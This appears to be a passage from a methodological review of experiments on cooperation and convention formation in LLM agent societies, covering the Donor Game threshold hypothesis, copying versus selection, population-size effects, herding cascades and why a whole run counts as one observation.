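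Other models of cooperation have no threshold. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, study a population whose payoffs change with its share of cooperators. For some payoffs, the population ends in full cooperation if more than half cooperate at the start and in full defection if fewer do. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, however, it settles at half cooperators from any mixed start. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the Donor Game has two stable outcomes when language models play it.

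### What five runs can show

If early giving had no connection with success, the three successful runs would still be the three with the most generous starts 1 time in 10, because there are ten ways to choose three runs from five. With so few runs, a formal significance test could not give stronger evidence of a connection.

Vallinder and Hughes also formed the hypothesis from these runs, so the runs can't serve as an independent test. The starting values didn't suggest a divide beforehand, since they are almost evenly spaced and the gap between 47% and 50% is no wider than the gaps on either side.

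The paper's supplement plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings, which may provide fresh evidence on the threshold hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, runs in which first-generation giving averaged below about 47% failed and those in which it averaged above about 50% succeeded. The supplement doesn't report these averages, but publishing them would be enough for a first check.

Early and late giving could be strongly linked even without a threshold. Half of each generation survives, and newcomers adapt the survivors' strategies, so a generous generation tends to be followed by another. If giving then drifted up or down at random, the runs that started highest would still tend to finish highest. The 1-in-10 calculation tests only the unlikely idea that early giving and success are unrelated.

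### First-generation giving is already an outcome

The figures of 44% to 54% are averages over whole games. Agents react to each other for twelve rounds in each generation, so these averages already include part of the feedback that the threshold is supposed to explain.

Two first-generation strategies that Claude wrote show how much can happen in that time. Both open with a gift of 40%. After that, one gives the average of the donations on record, up to 70%, and the other gives that average plus 10%, up to 100%. If all twelve agents used the first strategy, giving would stay at 40% in every round.

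With the second, if "plus 10%" means ten percentage points, giving would rise to 50% in round two, 55% in round three and 58% in round four, and reach 99% in the last round. Giving would average 71% over the generation. One clause would therefore make the two societies' first-generation averages differ by 31 points, even though the societies would look identical in round one.

Actual societies mix strategies, so the effect would be smaller, but a few clauses like this one could easily account for the difference between 47% and 50%. The real initial condition is the text of the twelve strategies, and the average donation is an early result of it. To test the threshold, an experimenter would have to set the strategies, not just sort finished runs by their averages.

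### How the wealth measure magnifies small differences

Vallinder and Hughes judge success by final resources, which grow much faster than giving does. Suppose every donor always gives the same share *d* of its holdings. Let *w* be the average holdings of the agents who are about to donate and *v* those of the agents who are about to receive. The two groups swap roles after each round, so

*w*(*t* + 1) = *v*(*t*) + 2*d* × *w*(*t*)

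*v*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) × *w*(*t*)

The first line describes recipients, who add the doubled gift to what they had and become the next donors. The second describes donors, who keep what they did not give away and become the next recipients.

After a few rounds both groups grow by the same factor *G* per round. Putting *w*(*t* + 1) = *G* × *w*(*t*) into the equations gives *G*² = 2*dG* + 1 − *d*, and the positive solution is

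*G* = *d* + √(*d*² + 1 − *d*)

At *d* = 1 this gives *G* = 2, which a direct calculation confirms. After the first round, half the agents have 30 units each and the other half have none. The 30 units then double in each of the eleven remaining rounds, reaching 61,440, so the average over all agents is 30,720, the maximum in the paper.

Applying the two equations twelve times, with 10 units each at the start, gives these results:

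| Constant giving | Growth per round (*G*) | Average units at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.12 | 37 |
| 44% | 1.31 | 238 |
| 54% | 1.41 | 554 |
| 75% | 1.65 | 3,483 |
| 80% | 1.72 | 5,413 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 30,720 |

Societies that give 44% and 54% thus end with 238 and 554 units, more than a twofold difference, although the calculation includes no threshold. The scale of the graph also makes the split look sharper. A society that gives 44% in every generation ends each one with 238 units, and on an axis that runs to 6,000 its curve looks almost as flat and low as that of a society in which nobody gives. A run that failed to build up cooperation may therefore not have collapsed. This distinction matters because the threshold hypothesis predicts that giving falls in such runs, not just that it fails to rise.

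But magnification can't explain the successful runs, in which giving increased. Agents must give about 73% to 79% to end with 3,000 to 5,000 units, and these runs began with only 50% to 54%. Vallinder and Hughes report that giving rose by an average of 4.35% per generation in the best Claude run. If that is a relative increase, giving that starts at 54% reaches about 79% after nine steps, which agrees with the final wealth.

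If every run had grown at this rate, a society that started at 44% would have reached about 65% and 1,400 units, compared with about 5,000 units for a start at 54%. Equal growth would therefore produce a wide gap without a threshold. But a society that gives 65% has built up cooperation, so something else must have held back the two failed runs.

Either a threshold or bad luck in later generations could explain why some runs failed to sustain cooperation. The model writes 54 of a run's 66 strategies after the first generation, and any of them may be unusually stingy. In some Gemini runs, cooperation rose and then collapsed, so a promising start doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation, at least for that model.

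### Drift without selection

Giving may also rise because of how newcomers rewrite strategies. If Claude tends to make any strategy it reads a little more generous, giving will increase over the generations even if generous agents are no more likely to survive. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility. In the best run of each model, Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o's were less generous.

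The evidence for selection is weak by comparison. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents who dropped out in six generations, about as many as chance would produce in ten. In the best GPT-4o run, this happened in two generations. Each figure comes from a single run that the researchers picked for its high final score.

One way to separate drift from selection is to remove the competition but keep the copying. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents that differed only in their system prompts solved multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds. In one market, wrong answers cost money and bankrupt agents dropped out. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from a successful agent's prompt. The model that did the rewriting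 was not told what the market rewarded.

In the neutral condition, no agent earned or lost money. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Any trend in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance.

Over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market and from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, so it rose about half as much with copying alone as it did with selection. The neutral rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117), and Pilgrim and colleagues conclude only that they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. The difference between 94% and 67% was significant (p = 0.041), which is evidence that selection raised accuracy beyond the level reached with copying alone.

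The neutral condition probably overstates the drift in the market. It replaced two agents per round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the market that punished wrong answers, so its prompts were rewritten more than twice as often.

Results from arithmetic agents that never meet can't show which way drift would push a Donor Game society, but the same control would work there. The program could choose the six survivors at random and show newcomers their strategies without scores or praise. If giving in Claude societies still rose, selection for cooperative strategies would not be needed to explain the successful runs. The experimenter could then test whether the drift depends on a society's initial strategies. If Claude made cautious strategies more cautious and generous strategies more generous, rewriting alone could create a threshold.

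### Two paths in Honduran villages

Human groups can also diverge into more and less cooperative ones, and they have been studied in much larger samples. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports a public-goods game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Each person played ten rounds in a fixed, anonymous group of five. In each round, players received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each lempira contributed returned only 0.4 lempiras to the contributor but 2 to the group as a whole. The stakes were considerable, since average local income was about 50 lempiras a day.

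Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, and the spread between players widened. A statistical model with two hidden states sorted players into a low state (average contribution 4.09 lempiras) and a high state (9.05 lempiras). From one round to the next, players had a 99.1% chance of staying in the low state and a 97.4% chance of staying in the high state. At these rates, about 92% of players who start in the low state and about 79% of those who start in the high state would stay there for all nine steps of a session.

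Papamichalis and colleagues estimate a village-level critical mass of about 60% (confidence interval 55% to 64%). When that share of a village's players contributed more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, the village had an even chance of finishing high. Around that point, the chance rose steeply with the share. This estimate is much firmer than five runs can provide, but it is a share of players, so it isn't comparable with the 47% to 50% of holdings in the Claude runs.

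The paper also calls 5.75 lempiras a tipping point, but players who contributed less than this tended to give more in the next round, and those who contributed more tended to give less. Contributions would move towards a stable outcome in this way, whereas they would move away from a threshold, and the paper's own theory treats the value as an attractor. Part of this movement is probably regression to the mean, since a player who gives an unusually large amount once will usually give less the next time. The pattern doesn't rule out a threshold for whole villages, but it isn't evidence for one.

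The 60% figure has the same weakness as the Claude runs. If some people are generous and others are not, contributions in a village with many generous people will start and finish high without any feedback between players. The evidence on feedback is mixed. One of the paper's analyses finds that players followed their group's previous contributions almost one for one. Another finds no clear effect of the group, but a definite effect of a player's own previous contribution.

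Fixed differences in character are a less obvious explanation in agent societies, because every agent in the 2024 runs was a copy of the same model. But the agents' strategies have a similar effect, since each agent keeps its strategy for as long as it survives, and a generous agent may simply keep giving.

### Starting points in other agent societies

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied the initial beliefs of societies that share a renewable stock of fish. Some societies began with altruistic beliefs, such as that the lake should be preserved for later generations, and others with selfish ones. Agents decide how much effort to put into fishing, can give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and vote on a common norm. A society collapses when the stock falls too low or the first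 agent starves.

Gupta and colleagues found that societies that began altruistic did not last longer than those that began selfish, which suggests that early cooperation did not decide the outcome. Societies of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30 rounds whether they began altruistic or selfish. Societies of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the limit of 50 rounds, especially when they began selfish. Altruistic agents sometimes caught so little that they starved.

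This is evidence against a general rule that generous starts lead to lasting cooperation. It applies less directly to the Donor Game, where agents cannot die from restraint and larger gifts always increase the society's total wealth.

In the repeated investment game of *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), a generous start also wasn't enough to sustain cooperation. Agents typically began by investing about 55% for the common benefit, then invested less and less. GPT-4.1 cooperated most at the start, but its cooperation also declined fastest. The decline stopped when 10% of the agents were fixed cooperators, and cooperation grew when 20% were. A fairly small change in who takes part can thus make cooperation in a society rise instead of fall. But the fixed cooperators stayed for the whole game, so the experiment doesn't show that an early push would have lasting effects.

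Vallinder and Hughes also tried to make GPT-4o more cooperative from the start. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder says that giving all agents a personality suited to cooperation raised GPT-4o's cooperation strongly, but that it did not then increase over the generations as Claude's did. This informal result doesn't contradict the threshold hypothesis, because a society that starts close to its cooperative stable outcome can't become much more cooperative. But it suggests that high early giving alone does not produce Claude's upward trend in another model.

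### Newer models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the ten-generation Donor Game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, which also rules out direct repayment but has no generations or selection. When agents could not share information about each other, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini, an older model, 36%. Cooperation rose when recipients could publicly comment on how donors had treated them. Reasoning models responded most closely to incentives, giving when a good reputation would benefit them later and refusing when it would not.

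Such conditional behaviour creates the threshold in the simplified game above, so newer models might well have one too, though not necessarily near 48%. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most of the model families it tested were moving away from plain image scoring towards a norm that supports more cooperation. A different norm changes how quickly free riders lose out, and therefore what share of conditional givers a society needs to sustain cooperation.

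*CoopEval* reports that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. But an agent has no reason to build a reputation in a single round, so this result doesn't show how generous the first generation of a current model would be in the Donor Game, or whether that generosity would determine how the run ends.

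## Population size, copied choices and what repeats across runs

If agents act independently, larger societies should reach similar outcomes across runs more often. One unusually stingy strategy may decide the outcome in a society of twelve agents near a threshold, but it would hardly matter among 1,200. When agents copy each other, an early accident can influence everyone who acts later, and adding more agents may not cancel its effect.

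### When chance averages out

In the five Claude runs by Vallinder and Hughes, first-generation giving averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between societies. Suppose the threshold for success is 48.5%, halfway between the highest first-generation giving in a failed run and the lowest in a successful one. Suppose also that agents' giving varies independently and that society averages are normally distributed. The standard deviation between societies is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents.

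| Agents per society | Standard deviation between societies | Societies that start above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 points | 60% |
| 120 | 1.3 points | 80% |
| 1,200 | 0.4 points | over 99% |

A larger population makes the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily cooperative. If the model's true average were 47.4%, as far below the assumed threshold as 49.6% is above it, the shares in the last column would be 40%, 20% and under 1%. Five runs aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of their mean is 1.9 points and the gap to the threshold is only 1.1. A researcher could therefore be confident that ten societies of 1,200 agents would all end the same way without knowing whether they would cooperate.

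### When copying preserves chance

Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how copying lets early choices influence later ones. Suppose a society starts with one agent who gives and one who keeps. Others arrive one at a time, and each copies a randomly chosen earlier agent. The first newcomer is equally likely to give or keep. If it gives, two of the three agents are now givers, so the next newcomer gives with probability two thirds.

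Within each run, the share of givers settles as the society grows, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Its standard deviation across runs is about 29 percentage points, whether the society has a thousand agents or a million. If a thousand agents each decided by coin toss instead, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points.

Real agents also use some judgment. Suppose each newcomer copies with probability *c* and otherwise decides independently. An early surplus of givers then shrinks on average in proportion to *n* to the power −(1 − *c*), where *n* is the number of agents so far. If agents copy half the time, a surplus among the first 10 agents shrinks to a tenth of its size by the thousandth agent. If they copy 90% of the time, 63% of it remains. The surplus still shrinks in the second case, but so slowly that the decline might not be noticeable in an experiment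 of ordinary length.

### Conventions in groups of different sizes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measures how outcomes change as a population grows from two agents to around 10,000. The agents play a naming game, in which a population can develop a shared convention. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt describes at most its last five meetings and doesn't mention a wider population.

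Calling a model for every choice would take a great deal of compute at that scale. But with two words and five remembered meetings, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated agents by drawing words at random using these probabilities. Smaller simulations that called the models directly gave closely matching results.

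For one pair of words, "White" and "African", individual GPT-4o agents had no preference, but societies of agents did, and the preference grew stronger in larger societies. The last column below follows from the published shares.

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Probability that five runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 20% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100%, after rounding | over 99% |

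The shares rise somewhat faster than they would under independent averaging. Under the square-root rule, a share of 59.9% at three agents would rise to 68% at ten and 93% at a hundred.

Flint and colleagues' explanation is that the source of agreement changes with group size. In a very small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a large group, no word gets far ahead by luck, so the model's response to mixed memories has time to determine the outcome.

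No single number of agents makes a society large in this sense. Llama 3.1 societies choosing between "short" and "tall" were already predictable with two agents, while chance still affected the outcome in societies of about 10,000 Qwen QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White". The favourite can also change with size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A result from twelve agents may therefore not hold for a hundred, and may even reverse.

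### Why the starting state still matters in a large society

As the number of agents grows without limit, chance drops out and the society follows a fixed equation. Physicists call this the mean-field limit, because each agent in effect responds to the average of the whole population. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

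d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term removes agents from group *k*, since every meeting rewrites a memory. The double sum adds those who enter or stay in the group. The probability that an agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent has memory *k* after the meeting.

The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome. Every agent in these experiments began with an empty memory, so all large runs with the same model and word pair started and developed in practically the same way.

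Agents that start from a different state could still settle on a different word. When all agents remember only one word, they usually keep choosing it, and this consensus may be stable. In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) calculated the stability of consensus on each word for 44 combinations of model and word pair. Consensus on either word is stable in 32 of them, including all eleven word pairs for both GPT-4o and Phi-4, a Microsoft model.

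"African" therefore won the large GPT-4o runs because an empty memory lies on its side of the dividing line. According to the equation, a large GPT-4o society that had already agreed on "White" would keep it. A hundred matching reruns of a large society from one starting state are therefore weak evidence about what would happen from another. The dividing line becomes better defined as the population grows. In small populations, the committed minority needed to overturn a convention can vary from run to run, as *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found, while in large ones it approaches a fixed value.

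A choice between two words does not always produce two stable states. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, and large societies kept using both words.

In the Donor Game, as in the naming game, all agents of the first generation start together. With more agents, the opening mix of strategies would vary less from run to run, so a very large society should become predictable there too. But a naming game rewards agents for agreeing, which makes two stable outcomes likely from the outset. In the Donor Game, an agent always gains in the short run by keeping its resources, and nobody has yet shown that the game has a second stable outcome with any model. The models tested in the naming game are also old by now, dating from 2024 and early 2025.

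### Groups of four and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied social dilemmas with somewhat newer, though small, models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, requesting a collective attitude in half of the prompts and a selfish one in the other half. Each model then turned its own strategies into code, which played the games.

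The simulated population has 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In each generation, the program sorts them into groups of 4 or groups of 64, which play for 20 rounds. Each user then compares results with another user chosen at random, and is more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user earned more. A run lasts 2,000 generations, and the researchers ran each game 100 times at each group size.

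In the public-goods game, contributions are doubled and divided equally. In the collective-risk game, everybody receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common-resource game, heavy harvesting depletes a stock that would otherwise regrow. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
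|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games, partly because group size changes the incentives. In the public-goods game, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4, but about 3% in a group of 64.

Chance also seems to help cooperation in small groups. Willis and colleagues point out that some groups of 4 will happen to consist entirely of collective users. Those groups do well, and other users copy them. If half the population is collective, 1 in 16 groups of 4 has this composition. A group of 64 almost never does, so users have no fully cooperative groups to copy. Larger groups can thus average out the chance variation that helps cooperation spread.

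The published standard errors also show roughly how much the runs differed. With 100 runs, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, provided that each run counts as one value. For welfare in groups of 64, the standard error rounds to zero in every game, so the standard deviation is below 5 points, and welfare was low in practically every run. In the common-resource game with groups of 4, the standard deviation of welfare was also below 5 points, but that of the share of collective users was roughly 15 to 25 points, so different runs reached nearly the same welfare with different mixes of users.

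Two features of the design make the runs more alike than Donor Game runs would be. The program changes about 2.6 randomly chosen traits per generation, or more than 5,000 over a run, so a population has many chances to leave the state it first falls into. All runs also draw on the same stock of strategies, so they can't differ because of luck in how a model writes its first strategies, which may have decided how the Claude runs turned out.

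A separate test, which kept the mix of strategies fixed, comes closer to the threshold question. In the public-goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies dropped sharply when the share of collective strategies was around 40%. Willis and colleagues suggest that these strategies cooperate as long as a substantial minority of the others do. Gemini groups had no such drop and did fairly well even when all their strategies were selfish. The drop shows that cooperation can depend steeply on who is in the group, but not that a population drifts away from the 40% mark in both directions, as a true threshold would require.

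### Popular songs in parallel worlds

The clearest evidence on copying comes from a repeat of the Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. They let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets, called worlds. In some worlds, people could see how often others had downloaded each song. Success in those worlds was more unequal and less predictable, because songs that got ahead early attracted more downloads.

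In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for 13 models. They generated 48 new songs with an AI music program and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. The agents acted one after another, and each had its own demographic profile and taste in music. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics to those songs and decided which of the four to recommend.

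Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who could not see each other's choices. In eight worlds with weak influence, each with 720 agents, the agents saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In eight more worlds of the same size, with strong influence, the program also sorted the songs by popularity. All recommendation counts started at zero.

To measure how differently these worlds turned out, Hashemi and colleagues used the original experiment's definition of unpredictability. Let *p*ⱼ(*i*) be song *i*'s share of all recommendations in world *j*. If a song gets 9% in one world and 3% in another, the difference is 0.06. Unpredictability, *U*, is the average of these differences over all pairs of worlds and all songs:

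*U* = average of |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)| over 28 pairs of worlds and 48 songs

For the independent world, the researchers randomly split the agents into two halves of 720 and compared the halves, repeating this 1,000 times. Unpredictability was close to zero for every model, so 720 independent agents were enough to average out chance.

When agents could see the counts, the same number of agents was not enough to make results repeat across runs. Unpredictability rose in all 13 models at both levels of influence, and sorting the songs raised it further in all but one. Models without reasoning were nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models. Under strong influence, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made no overall difference to the unpredictability of models without reasoning.

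The first 30 agents, only 4% of a world, had a lasting effect. A song's share among them predicted its later share better than its appeal in the independent world did. This held for every model under strong influence and for all but one under weak influence.

This seems to conflict with the naming game, where a thousand interacting agents made the result almost certain. The difference probably lies in the order of play. In a large naming game, many agents make their first choices before any word has spread, so early luck averages out. In a music world, the first 30 agents' choices shape the counts that everybody else sees, no matter how many agents come later. The number of agents who act before feedback begins may therefore matter more for predictability than the total. If so, a larger first generation would stabilize the Donor Game more than extra agents who joined later and learned from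 the survivors.

### Comparison with people

Hashemi and colleagues applied the same measures to the original data on people. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people. All 13 models exceeded the human level under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it under strong influence.

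In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was about zero under strong influence. A longer experiment might still have found some improvement, since improvement can be very slow when agents copy most of the time.

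The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked. Hashemi and colleagues say that ruling out these differences as the cause would require a human experiment with the new procedure.

Comparisons among the models are more reliable because every model faced the same task. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less unpredictable relative to their own independent world, with correlations of about −0.7 at both levels of influence. The strongest models of late 2026, none of which is among the 13 tested, may therefore vary less on this task. It is unknown whether they would also vary less in a social dilemma, because an agent gives up nothing by recommending a popular song.

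*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, by Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), also compares models with people, this time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played on the same two networks, of 625 and 604 players, as the participants in an earlier human experiment. The researchers chose Llama 4 from nine open-weight models for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to the human average. The table gives the standard deviation of players' individual cooperation rates.

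| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed neighbours | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Regular grid, neighbours reshuffled every round | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled every round | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The agents varied less from one another than the people did in all four settings. On the fixed grid, the agents cooperated 29% of the time on average. If every agent had cooperated at random with that probability, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would have been 0.064, close to the observed 0.069.

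These numbers measure differences between individuals in the same population, so they can't show whether groups of agents vary less from run to run than groups of people do. Two societies could each consist of nearly identical agents and still differ completely, if everyone cooperated in one and nobody did in the other.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also repeated the simulation 20 times and found a consistent relation between an agent's cooperation and its neighbours' previous choices. But the human experiment had one group for each setting, so the variation between simulation runs can't be compared with variation between human groups. The Music Lab's parallel worlds do allow this comparison, and most models varied more than people there.

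### Friendships that form again

Some specific features of a society can also recur. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same society ten times. Its fifty agents all used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and could post publicly, send private messages and join group chats. They had no task. Each agent had the same persona in every run and wrote its own memory during the run.

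In all ten runs, agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few partners. Two agents counted as a lasting pair if they stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Of 37 measured features of the society, 32 were stable across runs. For example, agents' tendency to return each other's direct messages was 0.82 on a scale up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

The tendency to connect with agents from the same region was among the less stable features, but the comparison may exaggerate its instability. It divides each run's value by the average of all ten, so a feature that averages close to zero can look unstable after a trivial change.

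Many of the same pairs also formed again in different runs. Sociable agents would sometimes find each other repeatedly by chance, so Alisch and colleagues compared the runs with shuffled networks in which every agent kept its number of lasting partners. Pairs that lasted in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as in the shuffled networks, and pairs that lasted in at least five were 2.7 times as common.

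Similar personalities hardly predicted which pairs would last. The first two hours of contact were a better predictor, and pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in that time were 1.24 times as likely as average to last. The personas thus seem to make certain friendships more likely, while events within a run affect whether they form.

Alisch and colleagues found recurring pairs beyond chance only with this model and this set of personas. The effect did not appear in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, and five runs would have been too few to detect it even in the original set-up. Agents in the Donor Game have no fixed personas that carry over between runs. The closest equivalent is their first strategies, which the model writes anew for every run.

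### What belongs to the model and what to the run

Features that summarize many separate decisions mostly repeat across runs, including the appeal of songs to independent agents, the overall shape of a social network and the way agents respond to their neighbours' cooperation. These features depend on the combination of model, prompts, personas and game rules. Alisch and colleagues, for instance, obtained clearly different networks with other models or personas.

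The outcome a society reaches depends more on the individual run than on the model and set-up, at least when the society is small or a few early agents influence the rest. Examples are the winning word in a group of three, the most popular song in a world with visible counts, and perhaps cooperation in a Claude society of twelve. The probability of each outcome still depends on the model and set-up. If three out of five Claude societies build up cooperation, that fraction is an estimate of the unknown probability that characterises the model.

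How much runs differ also depends partly on the model. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open-weight models in societies of up to 150 agents, with 10 to 15 seeds per setting. In this version of the game, one agent proposes a word and a second agent accepts or rejects it. If the second agent accepts, both forget all their other words. If it rejects a word that is new to it, it adds the word to its list.

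Mistral 7B needed about the same time to reach consensus at every temperature from 0.05 to 2. With Phi-3 14B, that time varied widely from seed to seed, and some runs had not reached consensus after 175,000 meetings. Phi-3 agents often rejected words already on their lists, so rival words piled up and the outcome depended heavily on the order of meetings. Even at a temperature of 0.05, Phi-3 agents held up to 34 words each on average, compared with fewer than four at a temperature of 2. De Nobili and colleagues report medians and the range of the middle half of the runs because a few very slow runs would have distorted the averages.

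The same contrast appears in the Donor Game, where five Claude runs varied more than five GPT-4o runs, which were nearly alike. Enough runs to describe one model well can therefore be far too few for another.

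## Why a whole run counts as one observation

The five Claude runs in the 2024 Donor Game experiment contain 60 first-generation agents and 7,200 donations. For the question of how Claude societies tend to turn out, they provide only five observations. The argument has three premises:

- The usual formulas for standard errors and p-values assume independent observations, meaning that one observation's chance deviation from the average tells us nothing about another's.
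- Agents in one run influence one another, through their gifts and through the strategies they pass on.
- Separate runs do not influence one another, because each starts afresh.

Whole runs are independent of one another, but the agents, rounds and generations within a run are not. The run is therefore the unit of analysis, the level at which a researcher counts observations. Each run of the same set-up is one replicate.

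Counting dependent observations as independent is called false replication, or pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run. The researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times. By default, Krishnamachari advises reducing each run to one number and calculating all statistics from those numbers. Huynh and colleagues likewise treat each game as one observation in their confidence intervals and tests, because the six players in their common-target game share a history and a lottery.

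A single run cannot show how much runs vary, however many agents it includes. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) cite reviews finding that nearly all such simulations report just one run, and compare this to drawing conclusions from a single case study. They ran their simulated forum 30 times.

### The cloned-agents experiment

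*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model stay interchangeable after they interact. Each run had eight agents, all using the open-weight model Qwen3-122B-FP8 with the same system prompt and settings. They had to divide a budget, which was a community grant in one scenario and money for a company's AI transition in the other. Four agents received a private brief that stressed one set of priorities, and the other four received a brief that stressed another. The briefs were the only difference between the agents at the start.

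In the main condition, the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, in two groups of four that had no contact with each other. In the comparison condition, the agents received the same briefs but did not talk, so comparing the two conditions shows the effect of interaction.

Every agent answered ten personality questions, unrelated to budgets, before and after each run. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores, and the average drift of the eight agents gives one number per run.

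| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average drift, community grant | Average drift, AI transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefs, then 30 rounds of solitary reasoning | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs, then 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation raised the drift by about 0.92 units in the first scenario and 0.91 in the second, or roughly 0.18 points per trait. In the grant scenario, all eight runs with conversation drifted more than any of the five without it. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and the observed one is the most extreme, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the other scenario, the p-value is 0.0039.

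The published effect size divides the difference by the standard deviation among individual agents and is close to 1 in both scenarios. The standard deviation among run averages is much smaller, and dividing by it gives an effect size of about 3.5 in the grant scenario and 2.4 in the other.

Agents given only a brief also drifted, because the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7 both times. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature 0, that drift disappeared, but conversation still produced drifts of 1.23 and 1.09.

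In the solitary condition, each agent made as many calls to the model as in the conversations but had no partners. This reproduced about three quarters of the increase. The remaining gaps of 0.23 and 0.20 units could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the drift may therefore come from building up a long history, whether or not other agents contribute to it. The effect also depends on the model. In follow-up tests with the same numbers of runs, it was clear in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini.

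### Does drift prove dependence?

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, but drift alone does not establish this. If 30 rounds changed each agent separately, average drift would rise even though the agents remained independent. The conclusion requires evidence that agents in the same run resemble each other more than agents in different runs do.

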